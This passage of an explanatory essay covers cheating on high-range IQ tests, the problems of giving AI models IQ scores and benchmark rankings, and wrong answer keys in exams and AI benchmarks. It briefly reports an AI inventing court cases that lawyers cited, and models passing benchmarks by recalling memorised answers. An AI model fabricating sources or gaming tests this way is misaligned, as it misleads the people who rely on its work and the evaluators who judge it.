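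Towers didn't think this was much of a gain. The less the scores on two tests agree, the rarer it is to pass both, but poor agreement is also a reason to doubt that the tests measure the same ability.

In 1999 a committee of the Prometheus Society, which aims to admit one person in 30,000, reached a much more favourable verdict. It concluded that Langdon's test and both of Hoeflin's could distinguish people at the one-in-a-million level. Four of the committee's ten members were psychologists, so its judgement deserves some weight, but expertise couldn't make up for the lack of a random sample.

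### Answers in public

By then, leaked answers had begun to make the tests useless. According to the Mega Society's *About* page, official scoring of Langdon's test stopped at the end of 1993, after the test was compromised, and the society rejects Mega Test scores from after 1994. Miyaguchi removed the Mega Test from his website after what he called a compromise in "high-visibility public forums" in late 1999.

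Members turned to the Titan Test, but it had the same weakness. Cole claimed that half of its answers were "easily available" on the internet. In *A Letter from Glen Wooten*, Wooten suspected that Cole was exaggerating, but pointed out that dishonest test-takers could always have used software to solve the problems. He also noticed that many successful applicants had backgrounds in computer science, mathematics or physics. Some of them may have written programs, or people with those backgrounds may just be good at such puzzles. In April 2005, *Answers to the Titan Test (a phoney IQ test)*, a Usenet post by gregw..., offered answers to anyone who wanted them. The Mega Society retired the test in 2020.

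Cheating is especially damaging to a test for rare people, because even a few cheats can outnumber the people the test is meant to find. If one in a thousand of the 3,258 *Omni* readers had cheated their way to a top score, there would have been about three cheats. On Redvaldsen's assumptions, the expected number of people at the one-in-a-million level in the same group was 0.15.

In 2004 Cole told Miyaguchi that he and other members of the Mega Society were in the very early stages of building an online test to get round the problem. It would never ask the same question twice, and would estimate each question's difficulty from the results as more people took it. The society now accepts two other tests by Hoeflin, the Ultra Test and the Power Test. According to Miyaguchi, the Power Test reuses problems from the Mega and Titan Tests, both of which the society had dropped because of leaks.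 Applicants still work at home without supervision, so they could also use an AI model to answer any problem it can solve, even if the answer hasn't leaked.

The Prometheus Society is stricter. According to its page *How to Become a Member*, it accepts Mega and Titan scores only from tests taken before 25 April 1999, and scores on Langdon's test only from before 1994. The Miller Analogies Test, the last test on its list that people could still take, closed in November 2023. The society hasn't approved a replacement, so only people with old scores can now qualify.

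## Can a machine be given an IQ?

Anyone can give a machine an IQ test and look up its raw score in the table for people. The result ranks the machine against people on those questions, but it is a poor guide to what else the machine can do, which is mostly what people want an IQ for. Other ways of scoring machines avoid this problem, but they reach the same ceilings as tests for very able people, and much sooner.

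An IQ is a rank within a group, so a machine must be compared with a group to get one. Researchers and commentators have compared machines with the norm samples of human tests and with other machines, and have also ranked them by how many people could match them.

### Machines on human tests

In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models from 2023 and 2024 11 of the 15 parts of Wechsler's adult test, and clinical psychologists marked the answers by the usual criteria. The researchers left out parts that require moving blocks or marking a page by hand, so the models got no score for processing speed.

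| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

Three models reached the test's ceiling of 150 for working memory. Most perceptual scores were at or near the floor. On Picture Completion, where the task is to identify what is missing from a picture, all six models scored 1 on a scale that goes up to 19.

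Almost certainly no person has a profile like GPT-4 Turbo's. If working memory and perceptual reasoning scores correlate at 0.6 among people, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 15 × √(2 × 0.4), or about 13 points. GPT-4 Turbo's gap of 100 points is about 7.5 standard deviations, while the largest gap among 8 billion people should be a little over 6. The simple average of its three scores is 112, which would suggest a fairly bright person but doesn't describe any of the model's abilities.

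Newer models do far better on visual puzzles, at least on a test that anyone can take online. Maxim Lott, who runs the website TrackingAI, gives AI models Mensa Norway's *IQ Test*, which has 35 visual patterns to complete in 25 minutes. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reported that OpenAI's o1 got 25 of the 35 right. By April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had an IQ of 150 on Lott's leaderboard, according to CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test*.

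That figure is odd, because Mensa Norway gives scores only from 85 to 145. Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) puts the "Vision" version of the same model at 145, tied with Grok-4.20 Expert Mode, so the two reports may describe different entries on the leaderboard. The two tied models have probably just reached the test's maximum. On the bell curve, 145 is one person in 741 and 150 is one in about 2,300. Somebody seems to have extended the scale past the test's maximum, which triples the model's apparent rarity.

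### Passing without the ability

In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe, two computer scientists in Australia, published a program of under a thousand lines that scored close to the human average on several IQ tests, though well below it on others. It had rules for common types of question, such as continuing a number series, and couldn't do anything else.

As early as the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved test questions of the form "shape A is to shape B as shape C is to which shape?" François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) points out that developers can study the tasks in a human test, solve the abstract problem themselves and code the solution. The program's answers then reflect the programmer's intelligence. Hernández-Orallo (2016) makes the same point about chess in *AI Evaluation*, saying that Garry Kasparov was really beaten by the research team behind Deep Blue,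 with the help of a powerful computer.

This objection is weaker against today's language models, since nobody wrote rules for pattern puzzles into them. But they learn from enormous amounts of text, which may include the test questions or discussions of the answers. To check for this, Lott wrote a second set of questions and kept it offline. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* (2025) reported that the model scored 136 on the public Mensa test and 116 on the offline one. On the bell curve, about one person in 120 scores at least 136, and about one in 7 scores at least 116.

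The offline questions could be harder, or Lott's conversion to IQ could be rougher, so the 20 points don't prove that o3 had seen the answers. The o1 model kept its lead over other models on the offline questions, which suggests that the ranking of models is more trustworthy than their IQs. Similarly, when researchers rebuilt two well-known sets of test images from scratch in 2019, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed mostly the same.

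### Would the same score mean the same thing?

Even with fresh questions, a machine's IQ may not measure what a person's does. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* against giving AI human tests, which they compare to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a zero would not show that the robot had died.

They propose a standard check, which psychologists call measurement invariance. A test has this property if, for people of equal ability, the chance of each answer doesn't depend on which group they belong to:

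P(answer | ability, group) = P(answer | ability)

Psychologists use the check to see whether a test is biased against, say, non-native speakers. If a question is harder for them than for equally able native speakers, a given score means different things in the two groups. Sühr and colleagues want the same check done for people and language models before anyone compares their scores.

Repeating digits shows how the property can fail. A person has to hold the digits in memory, and Wechsler's test stops at eight or nine digits. A language model still has the digits in its input when it answers, so it only has to copy or rearrange them. All six models in the Wechsler study got the maximum score of 19 on this part. A person with that score would usually score above average on most other parts, but five of the six models got 1 on Matrix Reasoning.

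Questions about practical judgement have the same weakness. In *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*, published in Scientific American, a psychologist who tried a verbal IQ test on ChatGPT gives the example of asking what you should do if your television catches fire. A sensible answer from a person is some evidence of how they would behave in a fire. ChatGPT has learned from a lot of fire-safety advice but has never had to act on it.

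Defenders of human IQ tests rely heavily on the tests' ability to predict, and machine scores are weakest at prediction. Models have done well on American bar exams, and people who pass those exams rarely invent precedents. Yet Sühr and colleagues point to three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing court cases that an AI had made up.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect this sort of mixture to continue. They call an intelligence "strange" if its strengths and weaknesses don't follow the human pattern, so that it can outperform every person at one task and fail at another that most people find trivial. They write that puzzle-solving goes with a wider set of abilities at best "in one species". They conclude that a high IQ score doesn't show that a machine is generally capable, and that a silly mistake doesn't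 show that it isn't. Gabriel Alfour argues similarly in the essay *There is no IQ for AI*, and adds that the habit of imagining such a number distorts arguments about AI safety.

### The case for testing machines anyway

Douglas Detterman, the psychologist who revived Spearman's law of diminishing returns, wanted machines to take IQ tests. After IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, he challenged its makers to have it take a set of intelligence tests designed for the purpose. Programmers could prepare the machine for the tests in the easier version of the challenge, but in the harder version it would have to organise its information by itself.

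Dowe and the Spanish computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo replied in 2012 with *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*. They agreed that the thinking behind IQ tests was a better basis for judging machines than chess or quiz shows, but they cited the 2003 program as a warning. They also objected that human tests leave out what nearly all people can do. Test-makers drop questions that everyone gets right because they don't help to rank people, but a machine might fail them.

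Some people still want one scale for humans and machines. In *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*, Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault take it as obvious that people and models can have different amounts of the same quality, and ask for a reliable test that both can take.

Detterman's harder challenge addresses the problem raised by the 2003 program quite well. If a machine did well on a large, varied battery that its makers had never seen, a collection of special-purpose tricks would be an unlikely explanation. But the challenge doesn't show whether the scores predict anything outside the battery, such as which models can run a shop or finish a month of programming. To test that, somebody would have to give the battery to many models and compare their scores with how they do on such tasks. A good result would answer much of the criticism. Sühr and colleagues cite one attempt of this kind,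 on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality, in which the models' scores did not predict their behaviour.

### Counting the people who could match the machine

Another approach is to skip the IQ test and estimate how rare it is for a person to be able to do what the machine has done. A "Math-IQ" table from July 2026 applies this to mathematics contests, which publish their results. It divides the number of Americans who reach each level in a year by the 4.1 million Americans born in a year, then converts that fraction to an IQ. The top levels come from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils.

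| Level | Americans a year | Rarity | "Math-IQ" | First AI credited with reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination | 7,000 | 1 in 600 | 144 | o1 (2024) |
| Place on the Olympiad team | 6 | 1 in 680,000 | 170 | AlphaProof (2024) |
| Olympiad gold medal | 5 | 1 in 820,000 | 171 | Gemini Deep Think (2025) |
| Perfect score, 42 out of 42 | 0.5 | 1 in 8 million | 177 | Celia and dots-note 3.0 (2026) |

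In the bottom row, one American every two years gets a perfect score. That is 0.5 a year out of 4.1 million, or one in 8.2 million, which is 5.16 standard deviations above average. This gives an IQ of 100 + 15 × 5.16 = 177.

The arithmetic is right, but the table counts only the people who scored 42, not everyone who could have. Most of the 4.1 million never enter a mathematics contest, let alone train for years. If, for every person who scored 42, ten in the same year group could have, the rarity falls to one in 820,000 and the IQ to 171. If a hundred could have, the IQ falls to 163. The IQ looks more reliable than it is because a hundredfold error in the number of people changes it by only 14 points.

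Another problem is that the level for team members depends on how many pupils a country may send. The limit is six, so six Americans make the team every year, however good or bad they are. If the limit were twelve, a team member's "Math-IQ" would drop from 170 to 168 without anyone getting worse at mathematics.

The Olympiad also has a ceiling. Its six problems are worth seven points each, so a pupil who only just solves all six and a machine that could have solved sixty both get 42. The table's compiler accepts that the machines' real level could be higher than 177.

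The table lists the two 2026 systems, made by the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu, as officially graded. That needs confirmation from the Olympiad's organisers, because the marks are for written proofs and a friendly marker can be generous. In 2025 OpenAI and Google both announced a score of 35, but the Olympiad's coordinators had graded and certified only Google's. The time allowed also matters. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, while Google DeepMind's AlphaProof took up to three days over some of its problems in 2024.

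Even if the organisers confirm everything, the score would still be a rank in one skill. By the same method, Deep Blue had a "Chess-IQ" of about 194 when it beat the world champion in 1997, since none of the nearly 6 billion people then alive was better at chess. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel put it, the cleverest chess program couldn't find its way to city hall. Converting a perfect Olympiad score to an IQ seems natural because a pupil who gets one is probably good at many other things, but that inference comes from experience with people.

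The method also fails for problems that no one has solved before. OpenAI claims that its GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. No person is known to have solved these problems beforehand, so the calculation divides by zero and gives no IQ. Helping to solve them doesn't prove that Astra outranks all 8 billion people, because only a few specialists had ever tried.

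### Ranking machines against machines

A norm sample of machines would remove the need to compare them with people, but it is hard to decide what counts as a member of the population. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 language models, many of them modified versions of a few originals. Under the usual ranking formula, the best of 4,500 has an IQ of 155. If someone uploaded 100,000 slightly altered copies of a weak model, the best model's IQ would rise to 166 even though the model itself had not changed. Nothing in the formula prevents this.

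Galatzer-Levy and colleagues tried a more modest version, a battery of 428 questions called the AIQ Benchmark. Its nine parts are modelled mostly on Wechsler's test, but some sequences have up to 1,600 digits instead of eight or nine. The researchers compared six of Google's Gemini models using a formula much like Rasch's, with the oldest model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, as the zero point.

| Model | Units above Gemini 1.5 Flash | Standard error |
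|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.69 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.32 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 3.47 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.95 | 0.34 |

On a question that Gemini 1.5 Flash has an even chance of getting right, a model 3.95 units higher should succeed 98 per cent of the time. This comparison is meaningful regardless of how many copies of each model exist. The name "AIQ" is slightly misleading, though, because the comparison isn't a rank.

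The study's main conclusion is that the models develop unevenly, and that their weakness with images may be a limit that more data and computing power can't overcome. Its own later results make this doubtful. Two of the nine parts use the same kind of puzzle about balanced scales, one in words and the other in pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 90 per cent of the puzzles in words and 69 per cent of those in pictures, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97 per cent of both. Accuracy at finding what is missing from a picture rose from 53 to 80 per cent.

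The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a more ambitious scale that covers many developers' models. No single benchmark suits all of these models, because old benchmarks are too easy for new models and new benchmarks are too hard for old ones. The index links the benchmarks through models that have been tested on more than one of them.

Suppose model A gets 50 per cent on an easy benchmark. Model B gets 88 per cent on the same benchmark and 12 per cent on a hard one. Model C has taken only the hard one and gets 50 per cent. With Rasch's formula, the gap between a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty is the natural logarithm of the odds of success:

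- A is level with the easy benchmark, because ln(0.50/0.50) = 0
- B is 2 units above the easy benchmark, because ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2
- B is 2 units below the hard benchmark, because ln(0.12/0.88) ≈ −2
- C is level with the hard benchmark

So C is 4 units above A, although they have never taken the same test. Epoch fits all the models and benchmarks together and also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

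The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does stretching the scale if the benchmarks' sharpness shrinks to match. Epoch therefore had to choose two fixed points, as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water, and set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These numbers resemble IQs but don't show how many people or machines score lower. Even the relative spacing between scores depends on the assumed shape of the curve and on which benchmarks exist, and there are many for mathematics and programming but very few for social skills such as tact.

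### Is there a general factor among models?

A single scale for all models makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Language models show this pattern more consistently than people do. In 2023 David Ilić applied factor analysis to the benchmark scores of 1,232 language models and found a general factor that accounted for 85 per cent of the variation, compared with Deary's estimate of 40 to 50 per cent for people.

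This is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the 1,232 models are closely related, which makes the sample effectively much smaller. The models also ranged from tiny to very large, and such a wide range raises correlations. The same year, Ryan Burnell, Hernández-Orallo and two colleagues studied 29 models and found that three factors described the results better than one. They labelled the factors reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

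Sühr and colleagues suggest that the shared factor may be little more than the computing power used in training, which depends on a model's size and on how much data it learned from. Ilić found a correlation of only 0.49 between size and the general factor, but this doesn't rule out the suggestion, because a small model can make up for its size with more data. If the suggestion is right, a benchmark that correlates with others shows only that they all reflect the computing power used in training.

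Thomson's theory that the general factor is only a total of many small elements could explain a general factor in machines. More training probably gives a model more of nearly everything, including facts, grammar and programming habits, and that alone would produce a strong general factor. As with people, the total could still be worth measuring.

A general factor among models is also compatible with "strange" intelligence. Factor analysis depends on how the models rank against each other, not on how hard the tasks are for people. If every model were very good at vocabulary and very bad at picture puzzles, but the better models were slightly better at both, the models would show a strong general factor and still have a profile unlike any human's.

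Chilson and Schwitzgebel's central argument is that any single score requires weighting the tasks, and that a different, equally reasonable weighting would give a different result. This seems right when comparing a model with a person. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, scores far above or far below average depending on how much weight pictures get. When comparing two models, the argument holds only if they are close, because a model that beats another on every task scores higher under any weighting.

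The top models score close together, so their ranking depends on how much each subject counts. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A model that did 10 percentage points better than its rival on law and 40 points worse on chemistry would gain about 176 right answers and lose 121. It would come out ahead, though Sühr and colleagues note that there is no reason to think law is a better sign of general intelligence. PsyPost reports that GPT-4 was also uneven across subjects in a study of IQ-style tests, getting 79 per cent of verbal questions right and 53 per cent of numerical ones.

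In *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, who work for an AI start-up, propose replacing the single score with a published profile of each model. The profile would show, among other things, how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy and how easily a user can talk it into a mistake. This would be more useful to someone choosing a model for a hospital. It can't show which model is the most intelligent, and isn't meant to.

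### Running out of questions again

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe the life of a benchmark with a formula close to the one for information in Rasch's model. A question's power to tell models apart is:

φ(difficulty − ability) × (1 − exposure)

The function φ is highest when the question is about as hard as the best models can manage, and falls as the question gets easier or harder. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far developers or models already know the question. An exposure of 0.5 halves the question's value. Human tests also become less useful as test-takers improve and questions become known, but people's ability changes by a few points a decade, while new models arrive every few weeks. Models beat the human score on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark from 2019, after about eighteen months.

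The AIQ Benchmark is already near its ceiling, although Galatzer-Levy and colleagues designed it to go far beyond human limits. Gemini 1.5 Flash got 144 of the 428 questions wrong, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got 22 wrong, 19 of them in two of the nine parts. The standard errors in the table above grow from 0.22 to 0.34 for the same reason they grow for very able people. The researchers say the present questions probably won't detect further progress, and recommend writing new ones and re-norming the test from time to time.

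Benchmark writers can raise a test's ceiling by discarding the questions that models can already answer. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions. The organisers first tried each question on leading models and rejected it if a model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). The low scores at the exam's release in early 2025 were therefore partly a result of this filtering. They were also partly due to chance, because a model with an even chance of answering a question correctly will fail it half the time. On a second try, it would get some of the questions it had failed right without having improved.

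FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, was expected to challenge models for much longer than it did. When Epoch released it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected or removed faulty problems in between, but those changes can explain only a small part of the rise.

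Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The benchmark descends from the puzzles that Chollet proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, where he argued that tests for machines should measure the ability to learn new skills and ignore knowledge already acquired. The test-taker has to explore unfamiliar games without instructions and work out the rules and the goal. At the launch in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 per cent. In September, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI software that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

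Those 37 points came from the equipment. Hoeflin had to decide whether people taking his tests could use reference books and calculators. Testers of machines face a larger version of that question, because the line between a machine and its tools is less clear than the line between a person and a calculator.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has a scale with natural units. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50 per cent chance of completing. In effect METR uses Rasch's curve but measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. The curve is symmetrical in the logarithm of time, so if a model with a one-hour horizon completes 80 per cent of tasks that are five times shorter (12 minutes), it should complete 20 per cent of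 tasks that are five times longer (five hours).

An hour means the same thing whichever models or people are tested, unlike an IQ point or a point on Epoch's index. But measuring a model in hours requires tasks near its own level. In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, as "at least 16 hours". Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were that long, too few to locate the horizon more precisely. The estimate is therefore a lower bound, as a perfect score on an IQ test is.

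METR can write longer tasks, but it must first time people doing them. Timing three people on each of 50 tasks that take 16 hours requires 2,400 hours of skilled work. For tasks of 160 hours, it would require 24,000 hours, or roughly twelve years of full-time work for one person. Esposito and Zhang expect the cost of useful questions to rise ever more steeply as models improve, because fewer and fewer experts can write them. Their evidence on experts' pay comes from a company that recruits such experts, but it is hard to doubt that the cost will rise. A task that no person can finish has no human completion time, so it can't be placed on METR's scale.

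## Must whoever marks the test be as able as the test-taker?

A marker can be much less able than the test-taker if the answers come with evidence that is easy to check. For example, anyone with a calculator can confirm that two numbers multiply to a third, even with no idea how to find those two numbers. For many other questions, the marker has to know the answer or work it out, and may mark down a correct answer from a more able test-taker.

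The case against any test for the very ablest goes roughly like this:

1. To score a test, someone has to decide which answers are right.
2. A test-taker abler than the examiners will find some right answers that they would not have found.
3. The examiners can't recognise those answers as right.
4. So the score is fair only if the marker, whether a person or a program, is about as able as the test-taker.

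A marker may recognise a right answer without being able to find it. Someone who has spent an hour stuck on a riddle, for example, often sees at once that the solution is right when told it. So although scoring requires deciding which answers are right, and abler people find answers others miss, it doesn't follow that the marker must be as able as the test-taker. Occasional marking mistakes wouldn't be enough to show this either, because a few mistakes may not change who comes first.

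### Ten thousand letters about three doors

In September 1990 a reader sent Marilyn vos Savant, the former holder of the Guinness record, a puzzle about a game show. A contestant picks one of three doors. One hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat, then lets the contestant switch to the other closed door. The reader asked whether the contestant should switch.

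Vos Savant said the contestant should switch, and she was right if the host always opens a door with a goat and always offers the switch. The contestant's first choice is right one time in three, and then switching loses. The other two times, the host has only one goat he can show, so the remaining door must hide the car and switching wins.

*Behind Monty Hall's Doors* (Tierney, 1991), in the New York Times, reported that Marilyn vos Savant estimated she had received 10,000 letters about her answer to the Monty Hall problem, most of them disagreeing. Close to 1,000 of the critical letters were signed by people with PhDs. Robert Sachs, a mathematics professor at George Mason University, told her that she "blew it" and that each remaining door had a probability of 1/2. If these critics had been marking an exam, they would have marked her answer wrong.

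The letters don't show that most mathematicians got the puzzle wrong, because people who agreed with her had less reason to write. But some very good mathematicians did get it wrong. SPACKlick's *Monty Hall Problem(draft)*, a Wikipedia editor's draft article, cites a 1999 account in which Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians in history, refused to believe the answer until he saw a computer simulation.

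Later events count against this argument, however. Vos Savant suggested that readers play the game and count the results, and classes from second grade upwards did so in more than 1,000 schools. Many of her academic critics eventually changed their minds, though few wrote to tell her. Sachs did, and he told Tierney that he was "eating humble pie".

Tierney also played the game with Monty Hall, the show's former host, at Hall's dining table. He won four cars in ten rounds without switching and eight in ten rounds with switching. This is weak evidence for switching, since a contestant with an even chance in each round would win eight or more out of ten about one time in 18. A hundred rounds would give much stronger evidence, because switching should win about 67 cars if vos Savant was right and about 50 if her critics were. A marker who can't follow the reasoning can therefore still check the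 answer by playing many rounds and counting the wins.

Hall then read the original column closely and noticed that nothing in it obliged the host to offer a switch. He played on, offering one only when Tierney had picked the car, and won the next eight rounds. Against a host like that, switching never wins. If the host had opened one of the other two doors at random and happened to show a goat, the critics' answer of 1/2 would have been right:

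- The first door hides the car: 1/3
- The remaining door hides the car and the host happens to show a goat: 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3

The two cases are equally likely, so switching makes no difference. Persi Diaconis, a specialist in probability, told Tierney that strictly speaking nobody could answer the question without knowing the host's motives. Vos Savant accepted that her wording was ambiguous, but said that her critics had not raised that objection. An examiner with "switch" in the answer key would still have to decide how to mark the answer "it depends on the host".

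### Wrong keys in ordinary exams

Professional examiners have also put wrong answers in their answer keys. One of the best-known cases is an SAT question from May 1982, based on an old puzzle about rolling one coin around another. Circle A has a third of the radius of circle B and rolls once around the outside of it. How many times does circle A turn?

The examiners wanted 3, because the large circle is three times as far around as the small one. The right answer is 4. If the small circle has radius r, its centre travels around a circle of radius r + 3r = 4r, and a rolling circle turns once for every 2πr that its centre travels:

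2π × 4r ÷ 2πr = 4

The options were 3/2, 3, 6, 9/2 and 9, so a student who knew the answer couldn't give it. According to Education Week's *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982), three high-school students in New York each found the mistake, and the College Board rescored 300,000 tests without the question. Some scores changed by up to 10 points on the scale of 200 to 800. It was the fourth error found in the SAT in two years.

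An earlier mistake, in the preliminary version of the SAT in October 1980, shows how hard it can be to detect a wrong key. One question described two pyramids, one with a square base and four triangular sides and one made of four triangles, and asked how many faces would show if they were joined at a triangular face. The examiners' answer was seven, since the pyramids have nine faces in total and joining them hides two. Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old in Florida, answered five. Math Lair's *Errors on the Mathematics Section of the SAT* explains that two pairs of neighbouring triangles lie in the same plane, so each pair becomes one face. Time's *Crumbling the Pyramids* reported that Lowen had got 48 of the 50 questions right by the official key and built a model to prove his case.

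The Educational Testing Service, which ran the PSAT, changed almost 250,000 scores. Then Lawrence Denenberg, a Harvard graduate student, proved that a third option was also correct. The testing service refused to give credit for it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Student Finds Third PSAT Answer*.

Statistics can miss a wrong key when nearly all the students make the same mistake as the examiners. Otherwise, the best students should do strangely badly on the question. Wainer (1981), in *Pyramid Power*, looked for this pattern in the answers of almost 830,000 students and concluded that even a detailed analysis would have given no clue, presumably because most of the strongest students also chose seven.

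In 1997 another 17-year-old, Colin Rizzio, found an algebra question in the SAT with more than one possible answer. Tes (1997) reported that it took three college-level experts to confirm the flaw, and that the examiners raised the scores of an estimated 45,000 students.

The examiners in these cases missed the right answer but recognised it once a teenager explained it. The students had to write letters and build models because an answer sheet has no room for reasons. So part of the problem is the exam's format. If test-takers could argue for their answers, examiners could correct at least some of the wrong answer keys, provided they could follow the arguments.

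### Wrong keys in AI benchmarks

AI benchmarks have more errors in their answer keys than school exams do, probably because the questions are much harder and fewer people have tried them. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. A model submits a short program that returns its answer. It gets one point if the answer matches the key and none otherwise, and nobody marks its reasoning.

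In May 2026 Epoch AI said in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. In June it released a corrected version. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the update corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, which together make up 42 per cent. In the hardest tier, 19 of the original 50 problems needed correction or removal. Some of these errors may have been in the wording and not the answer, so 42 per cent is an upper limit on the share of wrong answer keys.

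SWE-bench Verified marks answers by running them. It has 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. The model gets the faulty code and a description of the bug, and its repair counts as correct only if it passes tests that the model can't see. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping the ones that seemed fair.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit in which at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that models often failed. The audit found that at least 59.4 per cent of these tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. Some tests, for example, accept only one of several reasonable ways to fix the bug.

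About 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16 per cent, are faulty. A programmer who repaired every bug correctly could therefore score as little as 84 per cent. The best model at the time scored 80.9 per cent, so the benchmark had little room left to measure anyone better.

Wrong keys can also put people in the wrong order. Suppose an exam has 100 questions and the examiners have made mistakes in 10 of the keys:

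| Test-taker | Marks from the 90 sound questions | Marks from the 10 wrong keys | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect solver | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Rival who shares most of the examiners' mistakes | 84 | 8 | 92 |
| Rival who makes different mistakes | 84 | 0 | 84 |

The rival who scores 92 gets six sound questions wrong but gains eight marks for agreeing with the examiners' errors. A test-taker outscores the perfect solver if they share more of the examiners' errors than they make on the sound questions. The examiners would have no reason to suspect the result, since the rival did better by their key.

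Errors in the answer key do limited harm if test-takers' mistakes are unrelated to the examiners'. In the example, the perfect solver still beats the rival who scores 84, but by 6 marks instead of 16. Mistakes often aren't independent, though. Thousands of letter-writers gave the same wrong answer about the three doors. Language models learn from text by people much like the examiners, and may pick up the same habits. They can also learn the key itself. OpenAI's audit found that models had seen some of the programming tasks in training, and a model that remembers the original repair can pass a test that rejects other correct repairs.

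One way to find errors in the answer key is to re-examine the questions that the best test-takers get wrong, as OpenAI did. This helps, but it can miss errors that change the ranking, because nobody re-examines a question when the best test-takers agree with its wrong answer.

### Answers that a weaker marker can check

In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that the number 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime:

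193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927

Finding the two factors by hand took him a lot of work, but a patient schoolchild can check the multiplication in an hour. The factors are a certificate, which is evidence that lets a weaker verifier confirm an answer without being able to find it. The examiner also needs no answer key, and could set the question without knowing the factors or even whether they exist.

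Certificates are easiest to find for claims that something exists. A single counterexample refutes a general rule, and a route of under 1,000 kilometres proves that such a route exists. Certifying that something doesn't exist is usually harder. Showing the examiner a route doesn't prove that there is no shorter one, and the examiner might have to check an enormous number of alternatives.

An examiner can often check a program by running it. To check that a program has sorted a list, the examiner needs only to confirm that each item is at least as large as the one before and that no items are missing or added. But running a program on a few inputs shows only that it works on those inputs, and the SWE-bench audit shows that tests can also reject good programs.

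In mathematics, the strongest kind of certificate is a proof in a formal language such as Lean. The mathematician or machine writes out every step, and a small program checks that each one follows from earlier steps by the permitted rules. The program can't solve the problem itself, explain why the proof works or judge whether it is interesting, but it can confirm a proof that no human has understood.

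People still have to translate the question into Lean correctly. If the translator forgets to exclude zero from a conjecture about whole numbers, a test-taker could "disprove" it with zero, and Lean will accept the disproof. The examiner therefore needs enough skill to state the problem correctly, which is usually much less than it takes to solve it.

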